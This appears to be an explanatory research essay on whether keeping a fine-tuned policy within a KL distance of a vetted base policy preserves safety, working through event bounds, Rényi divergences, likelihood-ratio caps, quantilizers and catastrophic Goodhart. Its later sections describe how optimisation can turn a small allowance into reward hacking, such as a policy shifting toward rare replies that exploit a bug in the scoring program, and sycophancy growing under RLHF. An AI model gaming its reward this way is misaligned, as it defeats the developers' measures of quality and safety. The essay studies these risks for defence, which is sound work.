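# Does keeping a fine-tuned policy close to a trusted base policy preserve the base policy's safety?

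## Policies, reference policies and the distance between them

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI system that already works. Developers use it to turn a general language model into an assistant, or to make an assistant better at mathematics or programming. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an output, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Fine-tuning can also damage behavior that worked before. Developers often guard against this by keeping the new version statistically close to an earlier version they have vetted, either by penalizing the distance between the two or by limiting it.

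Researchers disagree about whether this closeness also preserves the earlier version's safety. Some theorems support the expectation that if the vetted system fails once in a million conversations, a new one that hardly differs from it will fail about as rarely. Others show that even when the new system may differ only slightly, an optimiser can concentrate that difference on harmful behaviour. Other results suggest that the reward matters more than the distance. Part of the disagreement arises because "close" has several meanings with different consequences.

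### Policies and failure events

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. For a driving robot, the state is its current sensor readings and memory, and the actions are steering, braking and accelerating.

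A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, or episode, and the horizon, written T, is the number of steps in it. Horizons for language models have become long. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the company Moonshot AI, reports an average of about 25,000 output tokens per problem on a mathematics competition.

The reference policy, or base policy, is the vetted one, and the fine-tuned policy is the result of training it further. A failure event is a set of trajectories that the developer has defined as bad, such as all those in which a robot hits a pedestrian or a model gives working instructions for a weapon. It has probability p under the reference policy and q under the fine-tuned policy. The question is how large q can be if the developer has a good estimate of p and knows that the distance between the two policies is at most d.

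### Measuring the distance

The answer depends on the distance. Suppose a robot approaching an amber light can either stop or drive on, and driving on counts as failure. The reference policy ("ref") drives on with probability 0.001, and the fine-tuned policy ("new") does so with probability 0.01.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Largest difference in probability that the two give to any event | 0.009 |
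| KL(new ‖ ref) | Sum over actions of new × ln(new / ref) | 0.0141 nats |
| KL(ref ‖ new) | Sum over actions of ref × ln(ref / new) | 0.0067 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | Variance, under ref, of the ratio new / ref | 0.081 |
| Likelihood-ratio cap | A limit on new / ref for every outcome | Must be at least 10 |

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The second row comes from 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.02303 − 0.00896. The robot is now ten times as likely to run the light, but only the last row shows this directly. The other measures weight each change by how often the action occurs, so a large relative change in a rare action contributes little. Chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to such changes than KL because it squares the ratio before averaging.

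The two directions of KL average over different policies, which makes a considerable difference for safety. KL(new ‖ ref) averages over the fine-tuned policy's actions, so it is infinite if that policy does something the reference never does, but small if it only stops doing something the reference does rarely. If training had removed driving on altogether, KL(new ‖ ref) would be 0.001 nats and KL(ref ‖ new) would be infinite. Being able to remove a rare action with so little change in KL(new ‖ ref) is useful when the action is a failure. But the action can also be a safeguard, such as handing control back to a human once in a thousand trips, and removing it would also give a KL(new ‖ ref) of only 0.001 nats.

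Language-model training generally uses KL(new ‖ ref). In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) say this direction is chosen for performance, because it lets the policy concentrate on a narrow set of high-reward replies, whereas the opposite direction tends to keep probability on everything the base model could produce. Most authors call KL(new ‖ ref) the "reverse" KL, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes it as the default in popular training software. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the same quantity "forward", so the order of the arguments is a safer guide to the direction than the name.

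The KL is seldom infinite for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that a model usually gives every token some probability above zero, although whole sequences can be extremely improbable. Requiring a finite KL therefore rules out almost no text.

### From one step to a whole episode

A trajectory's probability is a product. Each step contributes the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the state that follows. The environment is the same for both policies, so its factors cancel when one product is divided by the other, and the logarithm turns the remaining ratios into a sum. Averaging over the fine-tuned policy's own trajectories gives the chain rule for KL:

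KL over the episode = expected value of [ KL at step 1 + KL at step 2 + … + KL at step T ]

The expectation is over the states that the fine-tuned policy reaches. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state, or each state-action pair.

A small figure per step can therefore add up to a large total. If the robot meets 100 amber lights in a day and treats each alike, 0.0141 nats per light adds up to 1.41 nats, and the chance of running at least one light rises from 9.5% under the reference policy to 63% under the fine-tuned one. Over a reply of 25,000 tokens, 0.001 nats per token adds up to 25 nats. The fine-tuned policy's replies are then about 70 billion times more probable under that policy than under the reference, in the geometric mean. Much of that difference may be harmless rewording, and we cannot tell harmless changes from dangerous ones by the total alone.

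Published KL figures follow different conventions. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) writes the KL penalty as a sum over all tokens of a trajectory, while *CatalyticMLLM* (2026) divides the sum by the sequence length, T. A reader who mistakes the per-token average for the total will underestimate the distance by a factor of T.

Some systems run with no natural end, and their total KL usually grows without limit. These systems are usually described as Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A fixed policy in a fixed environment produces a Markov chain if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. Under mild conditions, the chain settles into a stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time it spends in each state. The mixing time is the number of steps until the starting state has little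 effect on the probabilities of being in each state. Suppose a delivery robot gets stuck with probability 0.001 per step and, once stuck, frees itself with probability 0.1 per step. In the long run it is stuck about 1% of the time, and each step removes about a tenth of the starting state's remaining influence.

### A penalty, a budget and a trust region

Developers keep policies close in several ways, and the literature often uses the same words for all of them. The best known is a penalty toward a fixed reference. Training then maximises

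expected reward − β × KL(new ‖ ref)

where the average runs over the training prompts and over replies that the fine-tuned policy itself generates. The coefficient β is a price per nat. It sets no ceiling, and the final distance depends on how much reward there is to gain by moving. The exact solution makes this plain. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of an online course on post-training, derives it, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each reply by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The odds between two replies therefore change by a factor of exp(reward difference/β).

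In the exact solution for the amber light example, the probability of driving on rises from 0.001 to 0.01 when driving on earns about 2.3β more reward than stopping. At β = 0.05, a value that Lambert reports for the training library open-instruct, a reward advantage of 0.12 is enough. At β = 0.001, the advantage needed is only 0.0023, which is well within the error of many scoring rules that give a correct answer a reward of 1. Real training stops short of the exact solution but moves the policy towards it.

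A KL budget instead limits the total KL over an episode, however much reward the policy could gain by exceeding it. Early work on language models came close to this. Lambert describes how Ziegler and colleagues, in 2019, chose a target KL and used a controller that raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% per update. This didn't enforce a budget, because the KL could overshoot the target before the controller corrected it. Lambert adds that practitioners have since gone back to a small constant β or no KL penalty.

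A trust region limits how far each training update can move the model from a given policy, usually the one from the previous update. The common method today is clipping, which divides each sampled token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the sample, and stops rewarding further movement once this ratio leaves a set interval. In *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open model, the interval is 0.8 to 1.28. The ratio does not involve the trusted base policy, so ten updates at the upper limit could multiply a token's probability by almost twelve.

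One objective can contain both a clip and a KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a formula for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that scores each reply against others to the same prompt) in which the clip is defined relative to the latest sampling policy and the KL term relative to the reference policy.

If developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy, then from the first reset onward the KL penalty no longer measures distance from anything they vetted. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to reset anyway. In its example problem, the base model gives an optimal reply at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training first drives that probability exponentially close to zero, even while average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover.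 A KL penalty toward the base model does not help at any strength, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward pulls the policy back only after the probability has collapsed. Resetting the reference permits a strong penalty at every stage while still letting the policy move as far as it needs to. The result also bears on safety because training in this example nearly eliminates a behaviour that the base model showed often.

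### Why developers adopted the penalty and where it stands now

The penalised objective predates its use on language models, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the 2000s. It became appealing for language models because of the reward model, a second network that learns to predict which replies people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that staying near the reference keeps the policy where the reward model had training data and where the language is sound. Shah and colleagues add that it helps protect against the loss of earlier abilities. The penalty can serve these purposes without guaranteeing anything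 about rare failures.

The reasons for the penalty are also weaker when a program, rather than a learned reward model, checks the answer. The penalty is becoming less common in such training, especially for mathematics and programming. *Olmo 3* (2025) drops it "as a common practice", because removing it allows freer updates and led to neither over-optimisation nor instability. *GLM-5* removes it from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *Kimi K2.5* uses a clip and a squared penalty, both relative to the previous policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and finds that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Removing the penalty also saves memory, as *R³L* (2026) notes, because the developer need not keep a second, frozen model loaded.

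Lambert sees the same trend in agents that use tools over many turns. For these agents, drift from the starting policy matters less than drift between the policy being trained and the slightly older copy that generates its data. In TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert co-developed, a small KL penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, and the final version sets β to zero. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also reports five training runs without a KL term on an NVIDIA model.

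Evidence that a KL penalty stabilizes training is mixed. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a coefficient of 0.001, the only one tested, did not prevent a collapse around step 900. The paper suggests that the penalty may limit the average deviation but not rare, extreme updates on single samples. *ReToolSQL* (2026) uses the penalty only to keep the policy varied early in training, so it lowers the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80.

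These pipelines still use KL, but they often measure it against a policy other than the base policy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a final stage that minimises the KL from the new model to more than ten specialist models, each already trained with reinforcement learning. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the comparison runs penalise KL to the policy that generated the latest samples. All of these recipes are open, and they do not establish what developers of closed models do.

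The formula printed in a paper may not describe what happened in a given run. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a KL term in its objective but lists a coefficient of 0.0 in its settings, which turns the term off. Even when the term is active, its gradient may be wrong. Shah and colleagues examined four common ways to put an estimate of the KL into training and found that only one yields, on average, the correct gradient for the KL of the whole reply. The version that GRPO made popular does not, although it trained stably in their experiments. The KL can be measured with or without a penalty. Lambert shows a run on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with β at zero in which the software still logged the KL to the reference, which rose and then fluctuated.

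## The case that closeness keeps rare failures rare

Ideally, a limit on the KL to the reference policy would keep rare failures rare whatever the reward. Rewards have flaws that nobody has found yet, so a useful guarantee would cover every policy within the permitted distance, including whichever one scores highest under a badly flawed reward. It would also cover every kind of failure that is rare under the reference policy, including kinds that nobody has thought to test for.

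Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that when very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, keeping KL(new ‖ ref) small "ensures they remain very unlikely". They go on to criticise relying on this when the reference merely imitates a trusted policy. Here the reference is the trusted policy itself, and a short theorem supports the claim. How much reassurance the theorem gives depends on how small the KL is and how unlikely the bad outcomes are under the base policy.

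### The event bound

Suppose a monitor labels each episode "failure" or "no failure", and the probability of "failure" is p under the reference policy and q under the fine-tuned policy. By the data-processing inequality, processing an outcome cannot increase the KL between the two distributions it might have come from. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) relies on the same property for a family of divergences that includes KL.

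The reason is easiest to see if we think of KL as evidence. Cohen and colleagues explain KL(new ‖ ref) as the average evidence that the fine-tuned policy's actions give an observer that this policy, and not the reference, produced them. An observer who sees only the monitor's bit cannot, on average, have more evidence than one who sees the whole episode. The KL between the two coins is therefore at most the KL between the policies:

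q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL over the episode

This is the event bound. The left side grows as q rises above p, so limiting the right side also limits q. The KL is the total for the episode, which is why Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think about total KL rather than KL per token.

A more explicit derivation shows what the bound leaves out. *FriendlyCore* (2021), a paper on privacy-preserving statistics, splits a divergence according to whether an event happens. For KL the split is exact, and it has three parts:

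- the KL between the two coins
- q times the KL between the two policies' failing episodes
- (1 − q) times the KL between their successful episodes

None of these terms can be negative, so dropping the last two gives the event bound. The dropped terms are both zero if training changes only how often the policy fails, and not the mix of failures or the mix of successes. The bound is then an equality, so no sharper bound can follow from p and the KL alone. Most real fine-tuning also changes the successful episodes, through new wording or better solutions, which increases the KL without adding failures. The bound gives the highest failure rate that the KL limit permits, and the trained policy may fail much less often.

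The bound is strongest when p is zero, because the left side is then infinite for any q above zero. Whatever is impossible under the reference therefore stays impossible at any finite KL. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation distance for this reason. A total variation limit of 0.01 lets a policy move one percentage point of probability onto any action, including one that the reference never takes. They also prove that the policy that scores highest on the flawed objective within such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal under that objective, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. Moving a given amount of probability uses the same total variation whichever action receives it, so the policy moves all of it to the top-scoring action.

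This property is a real safeguard when a robot's reference controller never exceeds a certain speed. It does little for language models, because they give almost all text a positive probability. For them, what matters is what the bound implies when p is tiny but positive.

### A failure rate of one in a million

Suppose the reference policy fails once in a million episodes, where each episode is a 4,096-token reply. Solving the event bound for q gives these worst cases.

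| Total KL (nats) | KL per token | Highest possible q | Multiple of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00000024 | 0.023% | 230 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000024 | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.000024 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1 | 0.00024 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 76% | 760,000 |
| 13.8 | 0.0034 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

At 0.01 nats, an observer who saw one reply could hardly tell which policy wrote it, yet failures may be about 1,600 times as common as under the base policy. They are still rare, at about one reply in 640. That rate might count as "very unlikely" for a rude reply, but not for working instructions for a weapon.

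The last row of the table corresponds to the reference policy conditioned on failure. This policy always fails, in the same ways and proportions as the reference does when it fails. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) point out that conditioning a distribution on an event of probability p gives a KL divergence from the original of exactly −ln p. Here that is 13.8 nats, or only 0.0034 nats per token over 4,096 tokens. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues limited a language model's total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats over 256-token transcripts, and they regard such a constraint as fairly tight. The 20-nat limit would still allow a policy to always do anything the reference does at least once in a million episodes.

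The bound is weak for rare events because KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Raising the failure probability from p to a small value q requires a KL of roughly q × (ln(q/p) − 1) nats. The logarithm grows slowly as p shrinks, so a safer reference helps little. If the reference failed once in a billion episodes instead of once in a million, the worst-case failure probability would fall only from 76% to 52% at 10 nats, and from 0.16% to 0.08% at 0.01 nats. To guarantee at most a tenfold increase over one in a million, the total KL would have to stay below 0.000014 nats, or about 3.4 billionths of a nat per token. Fine-tuning that changes anything useful is very unlikely to stay within that limit.

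The same bound limits common failures reasonably well. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested open models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. One checkpoint of OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers 3.0% of the time, and another 55.7%. If the base rate is 3.0%, a total KL of 0.01 nats allows a rate of at most 5.7%, less than double. The measured rates come from requests chosen to provoke failures, so they do not describe ordinary use, but they suggest that closeness can preserve a rate of a few percent much more easily than a rate of one in a million.

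### Two weaker bounds from similar limits

Many papers use a simpler result, Pinsker's inequality, which states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). It follows that

q ≤ p + √(KL/2)

At 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives about 7%, some 45 times looser than the event bound. It is nearly exact for an event with probability one half, but the amount it adds to p does not shrink when p does. From 2 nats upward it gives no information. Guarantees for safe policy improvement often have the same additive form. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) traces to Kakade and Langford (2002) the idea that a new policy's risk is at most the old policy's risk plus a penalty that grows with the distance between them. With an additive penalty of any practical size, the bound is nearly the same whether the reference policy fails once in a thousand episodes or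 once in a billion.

The direction of the KL also matters. If the developer limits KL(ref ‖ new) to 0.01 nats instead, the worst-case failure rate is about 1%, roughly six times the rate with the usual direction. This KL averages over the reference policy's episodes, of which only one in a million is a failure, so new failures raise it almost solely by leaving less probability for everything else. For tiny p, the worst-case rate is close to 1 − exp(−KL), and it stays there even when p is zero, so a limit in this direction can allow failures that were impossible under the reference policy.

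### Distances that give more weight to large ratios

KL is the mean of the log ratio between two policies' probabilities, so a policy can keep it low while making a few rare outcomes vastly more probable. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* that controlling this mean is enough for ordinary averages, but that bounding the probability of rare events requires controlling all the log ratio's moments, including the averages of its higher powers.

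The Rényi divergences provide that control. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α greater than 1, is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × ln( average under ref of (new/ref)^α )

As α falls towards 1 it becomes the KL. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + chi-squared divergence). As α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of new to old probability. Higher orders give more weight to the outcomes whose probability has risen most. (Dupuis and colleagues, and Birrell and colleagues, divide by a further factor of α, so their formulas look slightly different.)

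Each order has its own event bound:

q ≤ (p × exp(D_α))^((α − 1)/α)

*Private and Federated Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) gives a proof in a few lines. It writes q as a sum over the failing outcomes and splits each term into two factors, one containing the ratio and the other the reference probability. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, then separates the factors into two sums. Extending the first sum from the failures to all outcomes turns it into the Rényi divergence, and the second sum is a power of p.

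The formula comes from differential privacy, the theory of publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. There, the two distributions are those of a program's output with and without one person's record. Mironov calls the result the "bad outcomes" guarantee because it limits how much contributing data can raise the probability of something the contributor fears.

For α = 2 the bound becomes

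q ≤ √(p × (1 + chi-squared))

so the worst case shrinks with the square root of p. With p at one in a million and a chi-squared divergence of 1, q is at most 0.14%. A slightly different argument, which uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives q ≤ p + √(chi-squared × p), and this is much better when the divergence is small. At 0.01 it allows about 100 times p. The square root remains, however. Dupuis and colleagues met the same problem when they studied how sensitive a rare event's probability is to small changes in a model's parameters. The standard variance-based bound on the relative change grows as 1/√p, and they call it "rather useless" for rare events.

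The next table compares the measures when each is limited to 1 nat. It gives the highest permitted q as a multiple of p.

| Quantity limited to 1 nat | If p is one in a million | If p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 95,000 | 59 million |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1,650 | 52,000 |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio (a cap of 2.7) | 2.7 | 2.7 |

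The multiple stays the same as the failure becomes rarer only in the last row. This follows from the definition of D_α. If every failing outcome becomes r times as probable, the failures contribute p × r^α to the average of (new/ref)^α. Keeping that average below a constant C therefore only keeps r below (C/p)^(1/α). This limit rises more slowly for larger α, but for any finite α it still rises as p falls, so a rare enough failure can become many times more common.

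A limit at a single order uses only part of this family. The main theorem of Dupuis and colleagues applies to a known pair of distributions and takes the smallest bound over all orders, which can be very close to the true probability. Suppose a robot draws one steering correction per episode from a normal distribution and fails if the correction is more than 4.75 standard deviations to the left of the mean, which happens about once in a million episodes. Training then shifts the mean to the left by a tenth of a standard deviation. The KL is 0.005 nats, from which the event bound allows 870 failures in a million, while the actual rate is 1.6 in a million. Here D_α is 0.005 × α, and the smallest bound, at an order of about 53, is 1.7 in a million.

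Dupuis and colleagues show that the theorem becomes trivial once the KL exceeds −ln p, so at a failure rate of one in a million it gives no useful bound for a policy 14 nats from its reference. Applying the theorem also requires knowing the higher-order divergences, which depend heavily on rare outcomes with very large ratios. A modest sample will usually miss those outcomes.

Birrell and colleagues compared the two kinds of bound across a range of event probabilities. The KL bound was tighter for common events, but each Rényi bound became tighter once events were rare enough. Computing both takes little computation, so they suggest using whichever is smaller.

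They also give a case in which KL yields no bound. They fitted a distribution to the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries and asked how far the average of 1/lifetime, their measure of the failure rate, could rise if the fitted distribution were slightly wrong. Very short lifetimes make 1/lifetime arbitrarily large, so a KL limit alone cannot keep the average finite, but the Rényi bounds can. This problem does not arise for the probability that a policy fails, because a probability cannot exceed one. It does arise for the average harm when some failures are far worse than others.

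### The likelihood-ratio cap

Under a likelihood-ratio cap of c, no failing outcome can become more than c times as probable, so adding them up gives

q ≤ c × p

If fine-tuning can multiply the probability of any trajectory by at most c = 10, a one-in-a-million failure becomes at most a one-in-100,000 failure, and a one-in-a-billion failure becomes at most one in 100 million. For any nonnegative measure of harm, even an unbounded one, the fine-tuned policy's expected harm is likewise at most c times the reference policy's. Guaranteeing this limit for every possible failure event requires a cap on every trajectory, because a single trajectory is itself an event.

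Prinster and colleagues note that a cap on the ratio also bounds KL and related divergences. A cap of c keeps the KL divergence below ln c and the chi-squared divergence below c − 1. But a bound on these divergences does not imply a cap. The steering example has no cap, because the ratio at x standard deviations to the left is exp(0.1x − 0.005), which has no maximum. Any small shift of a normal distribution has this effect, and Birrell and colleagues call a cap "an untenable restriction in many cases". The absence of a cap is not evidence of danger, since the robot in the example was still almost as safe as before.

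For language models, there is usually a cap on how much more probable fine-tuning can make a reply, but it can be enormous. The cap has to apply to whole replies, because if each token may become 1% more probable, a reply of 4,096 tokens may become about 5 × 10^17 times more probable. The ordinary KL penalty also implies a cap if training reaches the exact solution. That solution weights each reply by exp(reward/β), so with rewards between 0 and 1, no reply can become more than exp(1/β) times more probable. At β = 0.05 this cap is about 485 million, which is far too high to protect against a failure with a base probability of one in a million. A cap of 100 requires a β of at least 0.22.

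Developers can also cap the ratio between the optimised policy and the safe one after training. Prinster and colleagues do this by rejection sampling, which discards some candidate outputs so that the rest stay within a threshold. They choose the threshold using data collected with the safe policy. Raising it from very low to high shifts the system from behaving almost like the safe policy to behaving almost like the optimised one.

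### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed a type of agent around this guarantee. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarises the proposal. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility. If the utility function omits something that people care about, that action may be a disastrous one that no person would have considered. Taylor's agent, called a quantilizer, instead ranks the reference policy's actions by expected utility and draws at random from the best fraction f, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With f = 1 it imitates the reference, and as f approaches zero it becomes a maximiser limited to actions that the reference might take.

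An agent that draws from the best fraction f of the reference's actions makes each of them 1/f times as probable and gives every other action zero probability, apart from ties at the boundary. Its likelihood-ratio cap is therefore 1/f, and its expected cost is at most 1/f times the reference's. Drawing from the top 10% can multiply expected cost by at most 10, and drawing from the top 1% by at most 100.

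A quantilizer with f = 1% has a KL from the reference of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Under a policy with the same KL but no cap, a failure with reference probability one in a million could have a probability as high as 38%. The quantilizer caps the increase at a factor of 100, so the same failure has a probability of at most one in 10,000.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that meet this cost constraint. If no action's probability may exceed 1/f times its reference probability, the most useful policy gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. In the forum discussion *explained simply quantilizers*, one commenter considers this theorem more important than the general idea of staying near a safe policy. The theorem applies when all developers know about the true cost is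 that the reference policy keeps it low on average.

The same commenter mentions an easier method that is almost as good, which is to draw N actions from the reference and take the best. This method can make an action at most N times as likely as it is under the reference, because it can return the action only if at least one of the N draws produced it. Choosing the best of 100 replies from a vetted language model thus gives the same hundredfold guarantee as drawing from the top 1%, without further training.

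A hundredfold increase may still be too much. A service that handles a million conversations a day and expects one serious failure a day from the reference could see 100 a day. If the reference fails in 1% of conversations, the bound reaches 100% and rules nothing out. MIRI gives related reasons why quantilization is not "a magic bullet". The method depends on the choice of reference, and it does badly when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or extremely bad consequences, since the reference's own expected harm may then be high. It also does badly in repeated games, because the increases multiply. If an agent draws from the top 1% at each of ten successive choices, the cap on the increase over the whole run is 100^10.

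The cap may also make a quantilizer too weak to be useful, because it limits successes as much as failures. A 1% quantilizer can make success on any task at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference. If the reference solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer solves it at most 1% of the time. Solving it reliably would take an f of about one in 10,000, but then a failure that the reference commits once in a million episodes could occur once in 100. A developer therefore cannot get a large gain on tasks the reference almost never completes while keeping a small cap on failures it almost never commits.

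## The case that an optimiser turns a small allowance into harm

The event bound describes the worst policy that a KL limit permits. A policy that changed at random within the same limit would almost never be that bad, because most changes to a language model's replies affect wording and not the failure rate. Training, however, favours changes that raise the reward, so if the reward overrates some kind of failure, training moves probability towards that failure. A small average difference between the two policies then gives little assurance of safety. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on training with faulty answer-checkers, notes that a KL penalty limits the size of a policy's change but not its direction.

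### What the penalised objective selects

For a single prompt, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective is the "tilted" version of the reference described earlier:

tilted(reply) = ref(reply) × exp(reward/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms, which gives reward = β ln(tilted/ref) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, and the objective becomes

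β ln Z − β × KL(new ‖ tilted)

as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows. The first term does not depend on the new policy. The KL in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the new policy equals the tilted one. The tilted policy is therefore the unique optimum, provided that Z is finite.

The exponential makes this optimum very sensitive to rare replies with high rewards. Suppose one reply in a billion exploits a bug in the scoring program and earns a reward of 1, while every other reply earns 0. The exploit's probability in the tilted policy is 0.002% at β = 0.1, 33% at β = 0.05 and 98.6% at β = 0.04. The exploit becomes more likely than not when the reward advantage divided by β passes 20.7, which is −ln of one in a billion.

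*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the tilted policy's distance from the reference as the policy's average reward divided by β, minus ln Z. For the exploit at β = 0.05, this is 6.1 nats, or 0.0015 nats per token in a reply of 4,096 tokens. The reward in this example depends only on whether the reply exploits the bug, so the tilt leaves the relative probabilities of all other replies unchanged, and the event bound holds with equality. Exact training would therefore select the worst policy the bound allows.

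This can happen even when failures earn low rewards on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares the average of exp(reward/β) among replies that have an unwanted trait with the average among those that lack it. The trait becomes more common if the first average is larger, and a few rare replies with extreme rewards can determine which is larger. When optimisation is weak, the covariance between trait and reward is enough to show whether the trait becomes more or less common. Suppose the exploits above belong to a class of failures with a total probability of one in a million, where one failure in a thousand is an exploit and the rest score 0.1 less than a normal reply. Failures then have a lower average reward than normal replies, yet the optimised policy still fails 33% of the time at β = 0.05.

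Testing the reward on the reference policy's ordinary replies may miss a rare bad reply that the reward rates too highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two ordinary outputs, each with probability 49%, and a bad one with probability 2%. The reward correlates positively with true quality under the reference policy, but the bad output has the highest reward. If its reward exceeds each of the others' by at least 0.1, optimisation raises its probability to at least 13% at β = 0.05 and at least 99.8% at β = 0.01.

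Real training falls short of this optimum because it learns from samples. A run that draws 300,000 replies from the reference has about a 0.03% chance of sampling a one-in-a-billion exploit even once. Training can still reach the exploit in stages if partial versions of it also earn extra reward, since each stage makes the next one more common. Training methods that search better therefore come closer to the tilted policy, and so to the worst case.

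### Catastrophic Goodhart

The argument is most extreme when the reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true utility plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty keeps training focused on the utility. Their answer depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at), and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. Log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, as is any distribution in which the probability of exceeding t falls like a power of t.

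Their first theorem states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are other distributions with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL from the original. The proof constructs them by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Outcomes above t each exceed t, so they add at least about c to the mean. The KL is roughly (c/t) × ln(c/(t × tail)), where "tail" is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases.

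Suppose the reward under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, so its mean is 1.5. The construction then gives these policies.

| Threshold t | Original chance of exceeding t | New chance | New mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10^−15 | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10^−21 | One in a million | 16.5 | 0.000034 |
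| 1 billion | 10^−27 | One in a million | About 1,500 | 0.000047 |

In the last row, the mean reward is a thousand times the original at a distance too small for any practical test to detect. With an exponential tail, exp(−t), raising the threshold t in the same construction doesn't reduce the distance needed for a given increase in mean reward. Adding about 10 to the mean requires about 10 nats whether t is 1,000 or 100,000.

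A further theorem extends the result to language models. Because the reward depends only on the finished text, a policy can make every text above the threshold more probable by the same factor while keeping the total KL for the reply as small as in the table. If true utility has light tails, such a small KL also keeps average utility at about the reference policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful when people make it a target. Despite the name, the outcome is only that optimisation fails to improve true utility.

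These policies are consistent with the event bound. In the last two rows, the policy picks an extreme outcome only once in a million episodes, so the failure rate is tiny even if every such outcome is a failure. For safety, the theorem matters most when harm has a heavy tail, because the same construction then makes average harm arbitrarily large while the KL stays tiny.

The result is much better when utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. The utility of the optimal policy then grows without bound as β approaches zero, so more optimisation always helps in the end. Kwa and colleagues find the same difference between light and heavy tails, under slightly stronger conditions, when they model optimisation as keeping only outcomes whose reward exceeds a high threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme reward almost always comes from one extreme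 error, so it provides no information about utility.

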